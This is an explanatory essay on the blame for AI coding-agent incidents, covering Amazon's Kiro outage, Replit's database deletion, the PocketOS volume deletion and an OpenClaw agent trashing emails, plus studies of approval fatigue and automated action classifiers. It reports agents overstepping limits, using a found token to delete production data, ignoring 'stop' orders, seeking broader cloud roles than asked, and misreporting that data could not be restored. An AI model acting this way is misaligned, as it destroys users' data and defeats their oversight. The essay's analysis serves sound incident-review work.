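Nobody seems to have published figures on how often agents and engineers with excessive access do damage with it. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases in which an agent deleted branches of shared code after misinterpreting an instruction, or tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness. In a later case, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to get a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it. Otherwise, the agent would have both created the overly broad role and used it.

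Anthropic chose these examples to promote that automated check, and they concern a different agent. They still make "coincidence" a strong claim for Amazon to make without publishing its evidence. An agent that tends to take drastic shortcuts is more dangerous than a cautious human colleague with the same overly broad permissions.

Amazon's argument also helps the engineer's case, perhaps more than Amazon intended. If any tool could have triggered the same failure, the weakness was already there, and anyone using the role could have set it off. Human-factors researchers would place that weakness at the "blunt end", with the people who design and grant access. An engineer would have made an error in the ordinary sense by granting themselves too much access, but not by using a role the way an administrator had set it up. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that somebody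 was surprised by what the role allowed.

### What peer review implies about the cause

Amazon said it had introduced numerous safeguards, but it named only "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that Amazon didn't define "peer" or say whether the rule covered access by agents.

The phrase can mean that a second person checks who receives access to live systems. Such a check might have caught the misconfigured role, and it fits Amazon's diagnosis well. The phrase can also mean that a second person checks each change before it is made to those systems. In that case, Amazon had concluded that an engineer working with an agent should not make such decisions without another person's review, even with a correctly configured role, and the deletion itself was part of the problem.

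On either reading, Amazon had allowed one person's account to reach production without a colleague's review, an arrangement the engineer had not designed. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production and that, "AI or not," such access probably needed peer review. Like Amazon, Middleton faulted the access, but directed the criticism at the employer.

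Amazon changed everyone else's access instead of only dealing with the engineer, which suggests it didn't think one careless engineer was the whole problem. This is imperfect evidence of the cause, because organisations often respond to an accident with whatever rule would have stopped it, as Dekker observed of airlines. Amazon may also have made changes to Kiro that it didn't announce.

The employer may also have influenced how carefully the engineer worked. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some clients (he didn't mean AWS specifically) complain of "lazy engineering", in which developers under pressure to deliver faster give the AI too much latitude. A weekly usage target also encourages this. It doesn't require anyone to run an agent unchecked on a live service, but it makes the decision easier to understand.

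### How often people approve without reading

"User error" would look much more convincing if Kiro had asked the engineer for permission and the engineer had clicked yes. How convincing would depend on how reliably a click shows that the engineer understood and approved the action.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are for routine commands that users should approve. But when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. People evidently can scrutinise an agent's proposals when requests are infrequent and informative.

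In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work, without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, a permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

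The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been more relaxed than an engineer at work. Anthropic was also about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes didn't change. The decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. Bainbridge had described much the same problem among people monitoring industrial plants.

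Developers' own accounts are only slightly more flattering. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

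One result in that survey counts against the Amazon engineer, if Kiro did ask for approval. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which would include a request to delete a production environment. But respondents may have overstated their care. Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through, and Salerno and colleagues' interviewees were much less sure than the survey respondents that they understood their agents. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they didn't expect.

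Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers more careful with approvals either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. An engineer who is conscientious about code can therefore still approve a command that causes an outage without reviewing it closely.

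Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Some unmeasured difference between the groups probably explains it, rather than warnings making people careless. Still, the result gives little reason to think that publicising disasters will teach users to read their prompts. Developers who checked edge cases (unusual situations that the code has to handle) or inspected diffs (displays of exactly which lines a change adds or removes) tended to be more careful about approving destructive commands. The sample consisted of volunteers and wasn't meant to represent developers in general.

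#### Rules written in advance

An alternative is to let people set permissions once, in advance, instead of answering each request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For a third group, a model handled some actions automatically and passed the rest to the participant.

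The people who decided on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. The people with standing rules let more of the excessive actions through overall. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had explicitly approved 133.

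Some of these approvals were probably sensible. For example, 88% of the first group allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet is closer to the Kiro case. About 35% of the people who decided every action allowed it, as did 59% of the people whose own rules had told the agent to ask. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because people with standing rules never saw the actions they had already allowed or forbidden. Even so, a record of approval is weak evidence that the user wanted or understood the action.

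#### Turning the requests off

Many developers stop the permission requests altogether. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. Others had written rules that allowed the agent to run any Python program without asking, which in practice lets it do nearly anything.

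In an earlier Anthropic study, which CFA UK reposted, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose above 40% as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had replaced approving each action with stepping in when they saw a problem. That is a defensible choice if they notice trouble in time, but severe failures seem to be the hardest to notice.

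Under the substitution test, these figures count in favor of an engineer who approved the deletion without reading the request, or who had turned the requests off, because many peers would have done the same. They are limited evidence, though, because an engineer working on a live AWS service should be compared with other people who work on live services. A developer trying out a game at home can reasonably be more relaxed.

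### What vendors did about the requests

Vendors have largely stopped trying to persuade users to read permission requests more carefully. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In this mode, a separate model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. The user hears about a block mainly when the agent can't find another way forward. AWS has added a similar option to Kiro called "Approve for me", in which a model checks actions that no rule covers and the user is asked when the model is unsure. Kiro also blocks some actions regardless of settings, such as the agent editing its own permission files.

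These changes are hard to reconcile with Amazon's defence of Kiro in February, which cited the default approval request as proof that developers were in control. Six months later, Anthropic argued from its own data that such requests often don't give anyone control, and the Kiro manual now describes a way to avoid most of them.

The user's access decisions still matter in auto mode because its check isn't fully reliable. An early version missed 17% of a set of 52 real overeager actions. In those cases, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user, for instance by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The check was supposed to catch misreadings of the user's intent, but it made the same mistake. Later, among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3%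 of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the check.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice covers an engineer repairing a live AWS service, so the complaint about supervision has some merit in a case like Amazon's. The complaint about credentials is stronger, because a narrower role would have blocked the deletion no matter how tired the engineer was.

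### Replit's response to a similar failure

Five months before the Kiro outage, another vendor, Replit, blamed its own product for a similar deletion. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent and posting about it. According to Fortune, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code freeze", when nobody should change the live system. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

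Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit could have blamed Lemkin, who had let an experimental agent work with access to a live database and had relied on typed instructions to protect it. Instead, the company introduced automatic separation between development and live databases, improved its tools for restoring data, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything.

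Replit's main remedy, like Amazon's, therefore concerned access. Masad said an agent working in development had deleted data from production, so the agent had access it shouldn't have had. But Replit treated that access as a defect in its product, while Amazon treated it as the user's error.

The circumstances explain some of this. Replit supplied the whole platform, including the database, so it could separate the two systems for every customer at once. Kiro works with whatever roles an organisation has set up, and Kiro's developers can't easily know which of those roles grant too much access. But in December the organisation was Amazon, which controlled both the roles and the tool. Publicity probably mattered too, because Lemkin was a customer with an audience and had posted the evidence, while the Amazon engineer remains anonymous and has given no public account.

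Lemkin didn't think he could have prevented the deletion by being a better user. He told Fortune that even if he had known then what he learned later, "the same things would have happened", except that he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone.

### Who investigates

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates serious air accidents and publishes its findings. France has an equivalent body. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts and data, but they don't write the conclusions about the cause. Under international aviation rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Because the French investigators published their report on Air France flight 447, readers could learn about the misleading stall warning and the gaps in training as well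 as the pilot's mistaken inputs.

In the Kiro outage, Amazon employed the engineer, built the agent, ran the service and held the records. It also wrote the post-mortem and decided what to tell the public. Amazon points to its Correction of Error process, under which it reviews incidents whether or not they affected customers. The Stack notes that Amazon publishes a full post-mortem for roughly one incident a year.

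The comparison is a little unfair to Amazon. Nobody was hurt when customers in one region couldn't look up their cloud spending, and airlines also handle many minor incidents internally. An internal review can be more candid than a public one, since the people involved don't have to worry about reporters or lawsuits. But Amazon has a product to protect, and outsiders see only its stated conclusion, so they can't check whether the engineers who studied the outage also concluded it was "user error."

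Three months later, in March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout, and the cause was also disputed. Fortune (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone then deleted the reference. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved code written by AI. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon traced the problem to an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information. The deletion may have corrected an honest mistake in a draft, but readers cannot tell without an independent investigator. They again have to weigh the account of anonymous employees against that of a company that names an engineer's action as the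 cause.

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of an investigator by collecting cases. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, looking for causes in the model, the safeguards of the surrounding software and the user's review of approval requests. The model was a cause in 168 reports and the safeguards in 218, as many failures had more than one cause. People who post complaints online are probably quicker to blame the product than themselves, just as companies are quicker to blame the user, so the proportions should be treated with some caution. Still, the safeguards were at fault in three-quarters of the reports, so a careless approval can seldom have been the only cause.

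Independent investigators would also need records of what the agent did, like those from an aircraft's flight recorder. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that they logged or audited their agents' actions. Amazon probably has better records than most. A log of Kiro's approval requests from that day in December would show whether anybody approved the deletion and what the request contained.

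## Public verdicts on the PocketOS database deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud host. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's exact command the next day, which Amazon has not done for the Kiro outage. Millions of people saw Crane's post, and many of those who replied thought the deletion was entirely his own fault.

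### Nine seconds on a Friday

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that Railway attaches to a service. To do that it needed a token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete data.

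The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. This took nine seconds. The production database was gone, the backups appeared to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

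Railway confirms most of this. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab prints the same command and accepts that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. But Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

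Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that restoring the data took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. If both are right, PocketOS's customers spent most of the weekend without their records because nobody had yet connected Crane with the people who could restore them.

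Crane doesn't say why an agent working on the test system could delete production data. Some readers inferred that both systems used the same volume, which would have been a weakness in PocketOS's own setup. The agent may instead have picked the wrong volume.

### Crane, his critics and the companies

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop an agent from damaging production systems, but Crane lists earlier cases in which its agents had ignored orders to stop. In one, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because they put every customer with production data there at risk. Its API deleted volumes without confirmation, it kept backups on the same volume as the data, and its tokens granted far too many permissions.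 The day before the deletion, Railway had been promoting a service for connecting AI agents to its platform.

Crane's list of necessary changes contains nothing for PocketOS to do and little for Anthropic, although Anthropic's model chose the command. He left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article, and mentioned the model mainly to head off the reply that he should have paid for a better one.

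The longest argument took place on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under jeremyccrane's post *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, which drew some 400 comments in six hours. The account is evidently Crane's own. A user called lmf4lol acknowledged that the vendors had failed ("despite Cursors or Railways failure") but wrote that "the blame is entirely on the author", because Crane had chosen to run agents on his business without checking how Railway worked. Another user, dpark, called the vendors' design problems irrelevant and would never trust data to a company whose post-mortem put all the blame on others. Even nzoschke, whose team holds reviews that blame tools and processes instead of individuals, thought that Crane was responsible for the token and the backups.

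Some of the harshest verdicts were factually wrong. On Hacker News, rdevilla asked, "You just gave an AI destructive write access to your production environment?" By both Crane's account and Railway's, Crane had not done so knowingly. He had left a token where the agent could find it, without knowing what access the token gave. That is still a fault, but a lesser one. Hindsight bias probably also made the verdicts harsher, since the commenters knew the token had been used to delete the database.

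Crane had defenders too. A user called ranguna argued that Crane was entitled to believe Cursor's claims about its safeguards. When someone replied that Crane should have known better, laszlojamf answered that "at some point you have to trust vendors". This argument seems right about Cursor's guardrails, which a customer can't easily inspect, but it is less convincing about backups, because PocketOS could have kept a second copy without trusting anyone's claims.

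Cooper and Abdelwahab, replying for Railway, differed in how much they conceded. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted a fully permission API token". The words "customer" and "granted" place the fault with PocketOS. Abdelwahab wrote more accurately that the agent had found the token. He also conceded that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick" when customers created tokens, so the easiest choice gave more access than the work required.

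Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the article, dated 29 April, includes no reply from either. It also wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's code editor. The two are separate vendors, and if the description were true, Railway would be answerable for the agent as well as the database.

### Seven conditions for the loss

At least seven conditions had to be present for PocketOS to lose its data that weekend. An accident investigator would identify each one and ask who controlled it and what that party could have known beforehand.

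| Condition | Who controlled it | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to solve a credential problem by deleting storage | Anthropic and Cursor | Coding agents, including Cursor's, had taken destructive steps before |
| The agent could read a powerful token | PocketOS stored it; Railway designed it | PocketOS knew it was a secret; Railway knew how much it allowed |
| The command ran without anyone stopping it | Cursor and perhaps PocketOS | Unclear, because nobody has published the settings |
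| Work on the test system could reach production data | PocketOS and Railway | PocketOS could have checked its own set-up |
| The API deleted the volume at once | Railway | A customer had reported the same kind of loss eleven days earlier |
| The backups became unavailable along with the volume | Railway | Railway described this in its documentation |
| PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere | PocketOS | It could have read the same documentation |

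#### The immediate deletion

The evidence of foreknowledge is clearest against Railway. On 13 April, a customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had used the same API command and deleted the wrong volume, which held production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API did not. According to Crane, Cooper replied that the PocketOS deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But his support staff had already told a customer that the API worked this way.

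The earlier case also shows that a person can make this mistake without an AI agent. The customer said they chose the wrong volume themselves while trying to fix a fault. The forum thread ends without any recovery, and the employee didn't mention the off-site copies that Railway later used to restore PocketOS.

Railway could easily have added a delay to volume deletions made through the API. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab shows code that could delete a volume either immediately or after a delay, so the safer method already existed. Within days of Crane's post, Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

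Crane proposed a confirmation step. On Hacker News, ad_hockey reasonably objected that programs call an API, so nobody is present to type "DELETE". Others pointed out that an agent trying to finish its task would supply the confirmation itself. Crane had partly anticipated this by asking for a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete, such as a text message to a person. But some companies need to delete volumes automatically. A delay before deletion doesn't interfere with them, and it protects the customer whether a person, a script or an agent sent the command.

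#### The token

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Crane could have created a safer token. Crane writes that "every token is effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including a project token that works in only one environment. On Hacker News, oskarkk explained the discrepancy by pointing to a post on X in which Crane said his was an "API token" and not a "project token", which means he had used one of the broader kinds.

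The name of the token option may have added to the confusion. According to Railway's current documentation page, *Public API*, selecting "No workspace" creates the broadest token, which gives access to all of the customer's workspaces. The label suggests the opposite of what the option does, a problem similar to those Fitts and Jones found in the design of controls.

Still, Crane was right on an important point, because project tokens limited where an agent could act but apparently not which operations it could perform there. A token for managing a live product's domains would presumably have to work in production, where the database was, so choosing the narrower token might not have saved it. Other customers had seen the problem. In a forum thread, mariocodesforfun had asked about read-only access, and another customer wanted a read-only token for "a little more peace of mind" when working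 with AI agents.

None of this explains why Crane kept the token in a file that the agent could read. Hacker News user root_axis thought it was enough to fault him that he knew the token was a secret that gave access to production infrastructure. A more lenient commenter, maxbond, called it "bad hygiene but an understandable mistake", which seems about right. Crane should have kept the token elsewhere, but he had no particular reason to look up what Railway's deletion command did, because he had never meant to use it.

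#### The missing approval

Cursor normally asks for the user's approval before it runs a command like this one, according to wk_end on Hacker News, though the user can turn these requests off by clicking something like "Always Allow". Crane doesn't mention which setting he used. If he had allowed such commands in advance, he is partly responsible for the missing approval.

The agent may also have been in "plan mode", which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. document8n, in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, describes a thread on X containing this claim, and a Hacker News commenter attributes the same claim to Crane. If it is true, a safeguard in Cursor's product failed and Crane's settings matter much less. Crane's article discusses plan mode but doesn't say that he was using it, so the claim is unconfirmed.

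The strength of the complaint about supervision also depends on whether an approval request appeared. A person who saw one could have refused it, but without one, somebody watching the screen would have had nine seconds to understand the command and stop it.

#### The backups

The best argument against Crane is that PocketOS had no recent copy of its data elsewhere, which has nothing to do with prompts. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among its caveats. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, an earlier customer, tlonny, had noticed the problem and was afraid of wiping the production volume by accident. Another user recommended keeping a copy off-site. PocketOS had customers who could not run their businesses without its data, so it had strong reason to do the same.

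Other customers relied on Railway in much the same way. In a thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer describes adding another backup only after reading Crane's post. The user document8n thought that needing a second provider to back up the first "seems excessive". Johnston's substitution test would therefore partly excuse Crane, but not Railway, which used the word "backups" for copies that a customer could lose together with the original.

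Railway and PocketOS could each have taken a precaution that would have made the deletion a minor nuisance. Railway had the clearer warning because a customer had just reported the same loss, though PocketOS's duty to its own customers was more obvious. Less is known about Cursor's share of the responsibility, which depends heavily on the approval settings. The choice made by Anthropic's model is also part of the explanation, because a careful engineer who found an unrelated token would probably have asked before using it to delete anything.

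### What "prompt better" could mean here

The safety rules that the agent broke were less explicit than they sounded, so the news that it broke them doesn't settle the complaint about the prompt's wording. Crane refers to a Cursor rule against running "destructive operations", but the version that the agent quoted forbids only destructive or irreversible *git* commands, unless the user explicitly asks for them. Git is a program that records the history of changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command.

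Critics can fairly say that a rule against deleting anything without permission would have covered the case. If the git rule came from Cursor, as Crane implies, the gap was in Cursor's wording rather than his. The omission is also a poor excuse for the agent, because anyone told not to overwrite code history without asking can work out that whoever gave that instruction would object to losing a database.

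A rule that mentioned only production data might not have helped either. The agent later wrote that it had expected the deletion to affect only the test system. If so, it could have deleted the volume while believing it was obeying such a rule. The rule would have had to cover test data too, or require the agent to check what was on a volume before deleting it.

The other rule the agent quoted was an order never to guess, written in capital letters with an expletive. On Hacker News, shiandow objected that a model can't follow such an instruction because it doesn't know when it is guessing. That is probably too sweeping, since models do sometimes express doubt, but the rule gave the agent little to check. Another commenter, dustfinger, proposed a better rule, which was to support every claim with evidence from the code, documentation or test results and mark anything else as unknown.

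"Prompt better" most commonly means writing a clearer request for the task. Nobody outside PocketOS can judge whether Crane's request was clear enough, because he quotes the standing rules but not what he asked the agent to do. The request may have been clear, or it may have told the agent to get rid of an error by any available means.

Crane and many of his critics agreed that prompt wording was not enough, but they disagreed about who should have put a stronger safeguard in place. Crane called system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". In the thread started by jeremyccrane, maxbond compared prompting to what safety engineers call an administrative control, which tells people how to behave, like a sign on a door. An engineering control, like a lock, prevents the harm or makes it much harder to cause.

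### The agent's "confession"

After the agent deleted the database, Crane asked it why. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, had run a destructive action that nobody had requested, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing" and used the word "confession" in his headline. The agent's statement is much weaker evidence than a confession from a person who remembers the event, and even those confessions can be false.

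A language model composes its answer from the text available to it. When the agent wrote its confession, that text included the command, the result and a question that invited an admission of fault. A model can write a plausible, apologetic explanation from that material whether or not the explanation describes what produced the command. A commenter in the FreeBSD Forums thread *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* compared the confession to one from a deck of tarot cards.

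That comparison goes a little too far, because the agent at least had a record of its actions to work from, and it may have had some access to its internal states. On Hacker News, pierrekin argued that a model has no access to its earlier thoughts, and XenophileJKO replied by citing Anthropic experiments that found models have some ability to report on their internal states. But another user quoted Anthropic's summary that "most of the time models fail to demonstrate introspection", and dwheeler called the access "limited and unreliable". A reader can't tell from the agent's answer whether introspection worked in that case.

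The contents of the confession are another reason for caution. The agent claimed to have broken every principle it was given, but one of the rules it quoted was the git rule, which it had not literally broken. It listed its failure to read Railway's documentation on volumes, an omission that is easy to spot in hindsight. The supposedly full admission, as Crane reproduces it, also doesn't mention that the agent took the token from an unrelated file, which was arguably the most alarming thing it did.

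An agent's account of an incident can be false. Replit's agent had earlier told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his data, but he then restored it. People's accounts are unreliable too. On Hacker News, vidarh cited experiments in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected made up reasons for choices they had not consciously made. Crash investigators still consider a pilot's account, but they compare it with the flight recorder.

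The agent's account could serve as a lead in the same way. Its most useful sentence is the claim that the agent expected the deletion to affect only the test system. That would explain why the command seemed reasonable at the time, as the principle of local rationality requires. Somebody with the full session log could also test the claim, because the log should show whether the agent had looked up the volume before deleting it, and any reasoning it wrote down beforehand. If the agent had already seen that the volume held production data, its claim that it guessed wrong would be false.

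## Why users blame their own wording

Jer Crane blamed Cursor and Railway for the loss of PocketOS's database, but many users blame themselves when an agent fails them. They decide that they asked for the wrong thing or asked badly, sometimes before anyone has accused them. Fred Hebert, a software engineer who writes about how people keep complex systems running, offers an explanation in *The Gap Through Which We Praise the Machine* (2025), an essay on his website. He theorizes that people are extremely good at adapting to their tools but greatly underestimate how much they adapt. As a result, the agent gets credit for successes while failures are blamed on the user's prompting.

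### The newest version of a component

In one of Hebert's examples, a minor mishap, a colleague asked for the newest version of a software component (ready-made code that other programs build on) and got an older one. The colleague blamed the request.

The request seems clear, since "the newest version" has one ordinary meaning and anyone can look up which version it is. But a language model learns from text that ends at a certain date and usually covers older versions more than recent ones. Unless an agent checks the published list, it may well choose a version that was the newest a year ago. So the likely fault is that the agent didn't check the list, though most agents can do so in seconds.

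Next time, the colleague will probably type the version number, and the agent will probably get it right. But the colleague will have to look up the number, which was part of the job they were trying to hand over, and remember from the earlier failure that agents are unreliable about recent releases. Anyone watching will see only that the agent picked the right version. If the colleague later forgets to include the number, the failure will again look like the result of a careless prompt.

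Users do a lot of the work themselves. They split tasks into pieces that an agent can manage, find the documents it needs, and start again when they notice it has gone off course. Professionals also build checks around the agent. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), says the code Claude writes there goes through many automated tests, daily runs that feed programs unusual inputs, and automated reviews of quality and security. Without these, he says, the code can become a mess. A beginner who has none of these checks and gets a mess may conclude that Anthropic's engineers simply write better prompts.

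### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Hebert's argument draws on ergonomics, the study of how people work and how to fit the work to them. Ergonomists distinguish work-as-imagined, the job as its managers and designers picture it, from work-as-done, the job as people actually do it. French-speaking researchers made an early version of this distinction, between the task an employer prescribes and what the worker really does. The two differ because no procedure covers every situation. Workers fill the gaps so routinely that other people seldom notice, and the workers may not notice either. The gaps become obvious when a union tells its members to work to rule, because the work slows down or stops when everyone follows the written procedures exactly.

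Work with an AI agent includes splitting up tasks, checking results and restarting. People who imagine it as only typing a request and receiving the result will see the prompt as the only human contribution to examine when a task fails. This would explain why they so often blame the wording, even when it was clear.

Hebert's essay gives a theory with examples but doesn't measure how often users blame themselves, and at least one user, Crane, plainly didn't. The theory also depends on people blaming themselves when they can't see what went wrong, and a small usability study offers some evidence that they do.

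### Thirty-one beginners

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people in the United States try two general-purpose agents, Operator and Manus. Most often used chatbots, but none had used agents like these. During an hour-long video call, each participant attempted two of three tasks while thinking aloud. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Shome and colleagues had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple and doable.

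Even so, 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error. Some websites, for instance, detected a bot and blocked the agent. Operator generally froze when this happened, without an error message or any advice, and many participants didn't realise anything had failed. Those who tried to explain the delay suggested that the website was incompatible with Operator, that their computer's security settings were interfering, or that they had made a mistake. One said they hadn't realised it was failing and that this "could just be my own ignorance of the platform".

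The same participant blamed the agent when they could see the fault. They had asked for a talk about bats and received a series of bat photographs with hardly any text. They said the agent had wrongly assumed that they were an expert on bats. They could judge the agent's work by looking at the slides, but when the browser froze, they could judge only their own behaviour.

The study also describes "prompt gambling", in which people hesitated over a prompt because they didn't know what it would make the agent do. Some wrote long, detailed prompts to keep the agent from going wrong. Others asked for only the first step, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. One participant felt that the initial prompt had to be "perfect". People who start with that belief will readily blame the prompt for a poor result.

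This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how common self-blame is. Shome and colleagues don't say how many of the 14 participants blamed themselves, and the interviewer asked people to interpret the blockages, so some explanations may have been guesses prompted by the question. Participants also sometimes criticized the agents. On a usability questionnaire scored out of 100, they gave Operator 88.8 for holiday planning but only 69.8 for slides, the task on which websites frequently blocked it. One participant complained that Operator was "throwing the job back at me" when it asked them to sign in to Google Slides.

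### Summer Yue's "rookie mistake"

Beginners can reasonably suspect that they are doing something wrong. But Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, also blamed herself after her OpenClaw agent removed more than 200 emails in February 2026.

Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and then wait. *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* (Landymore) describes the screenshots she posted. The agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't already on a list of emails to keep. Yue told it not to, then told it to stop, then repeated that in capitals. It carried on, so she ran to her computer to halt it.

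A veteran programmer asked whether she had deliberately tested the agent's guardrails or made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she replied. Both options were about what she had done, and neither included a possible fault in OpenClaw.

Yue admitted to overconfidence. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, so she trusted it with her real one. That was an error of judgement, because a small inbox can't reveal a fault that appears only with a large one. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believed that the size of her real inbox had triggered compaction, in which the software summarises the older part of a conversation so that the conversation fits within the amount of text the model can handle. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the summary left out her instruction to wait.

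If that is right, her wording was fine and OpenClaw discarded it. Putting the instruction in a standing rule file might have protected it, but she would have had to know that a chat message can disappear. The agent told Yue that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That is hard to reconcile with compaction, but she had just asked about the instruction, so the agent's answer doesn't settle whether it had been lost.

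Onlookers found one fault with Yue's wording. According to Tom's Hardware, they told her that OpenClaw's built-in stop command is the word "stop" alone. Yue had written "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". If they were right, the model received her messages as more text to interpret, while "stop" alone would have halted it. Like the flap and wheel levers in wartime bombers, the two inputs are similar but have very different effects, and the user has to choose between them in a hurry.

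Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, sets Yue's admission beside the first sentence on OpenClaw's website, which promised that it "clears your inbox". He also quotes Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, who said that if Meta's head of AI safety was having problems, everyone should ask how to test such systems properly. Crawford was worried about accountability laundering, in which companies escape responsibility by saying that the algorithm did it. A user who apologises in public makes it even easier for the company to escape responsibility, because it doesn't have to say anything.

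### Alexey Grigorev's database

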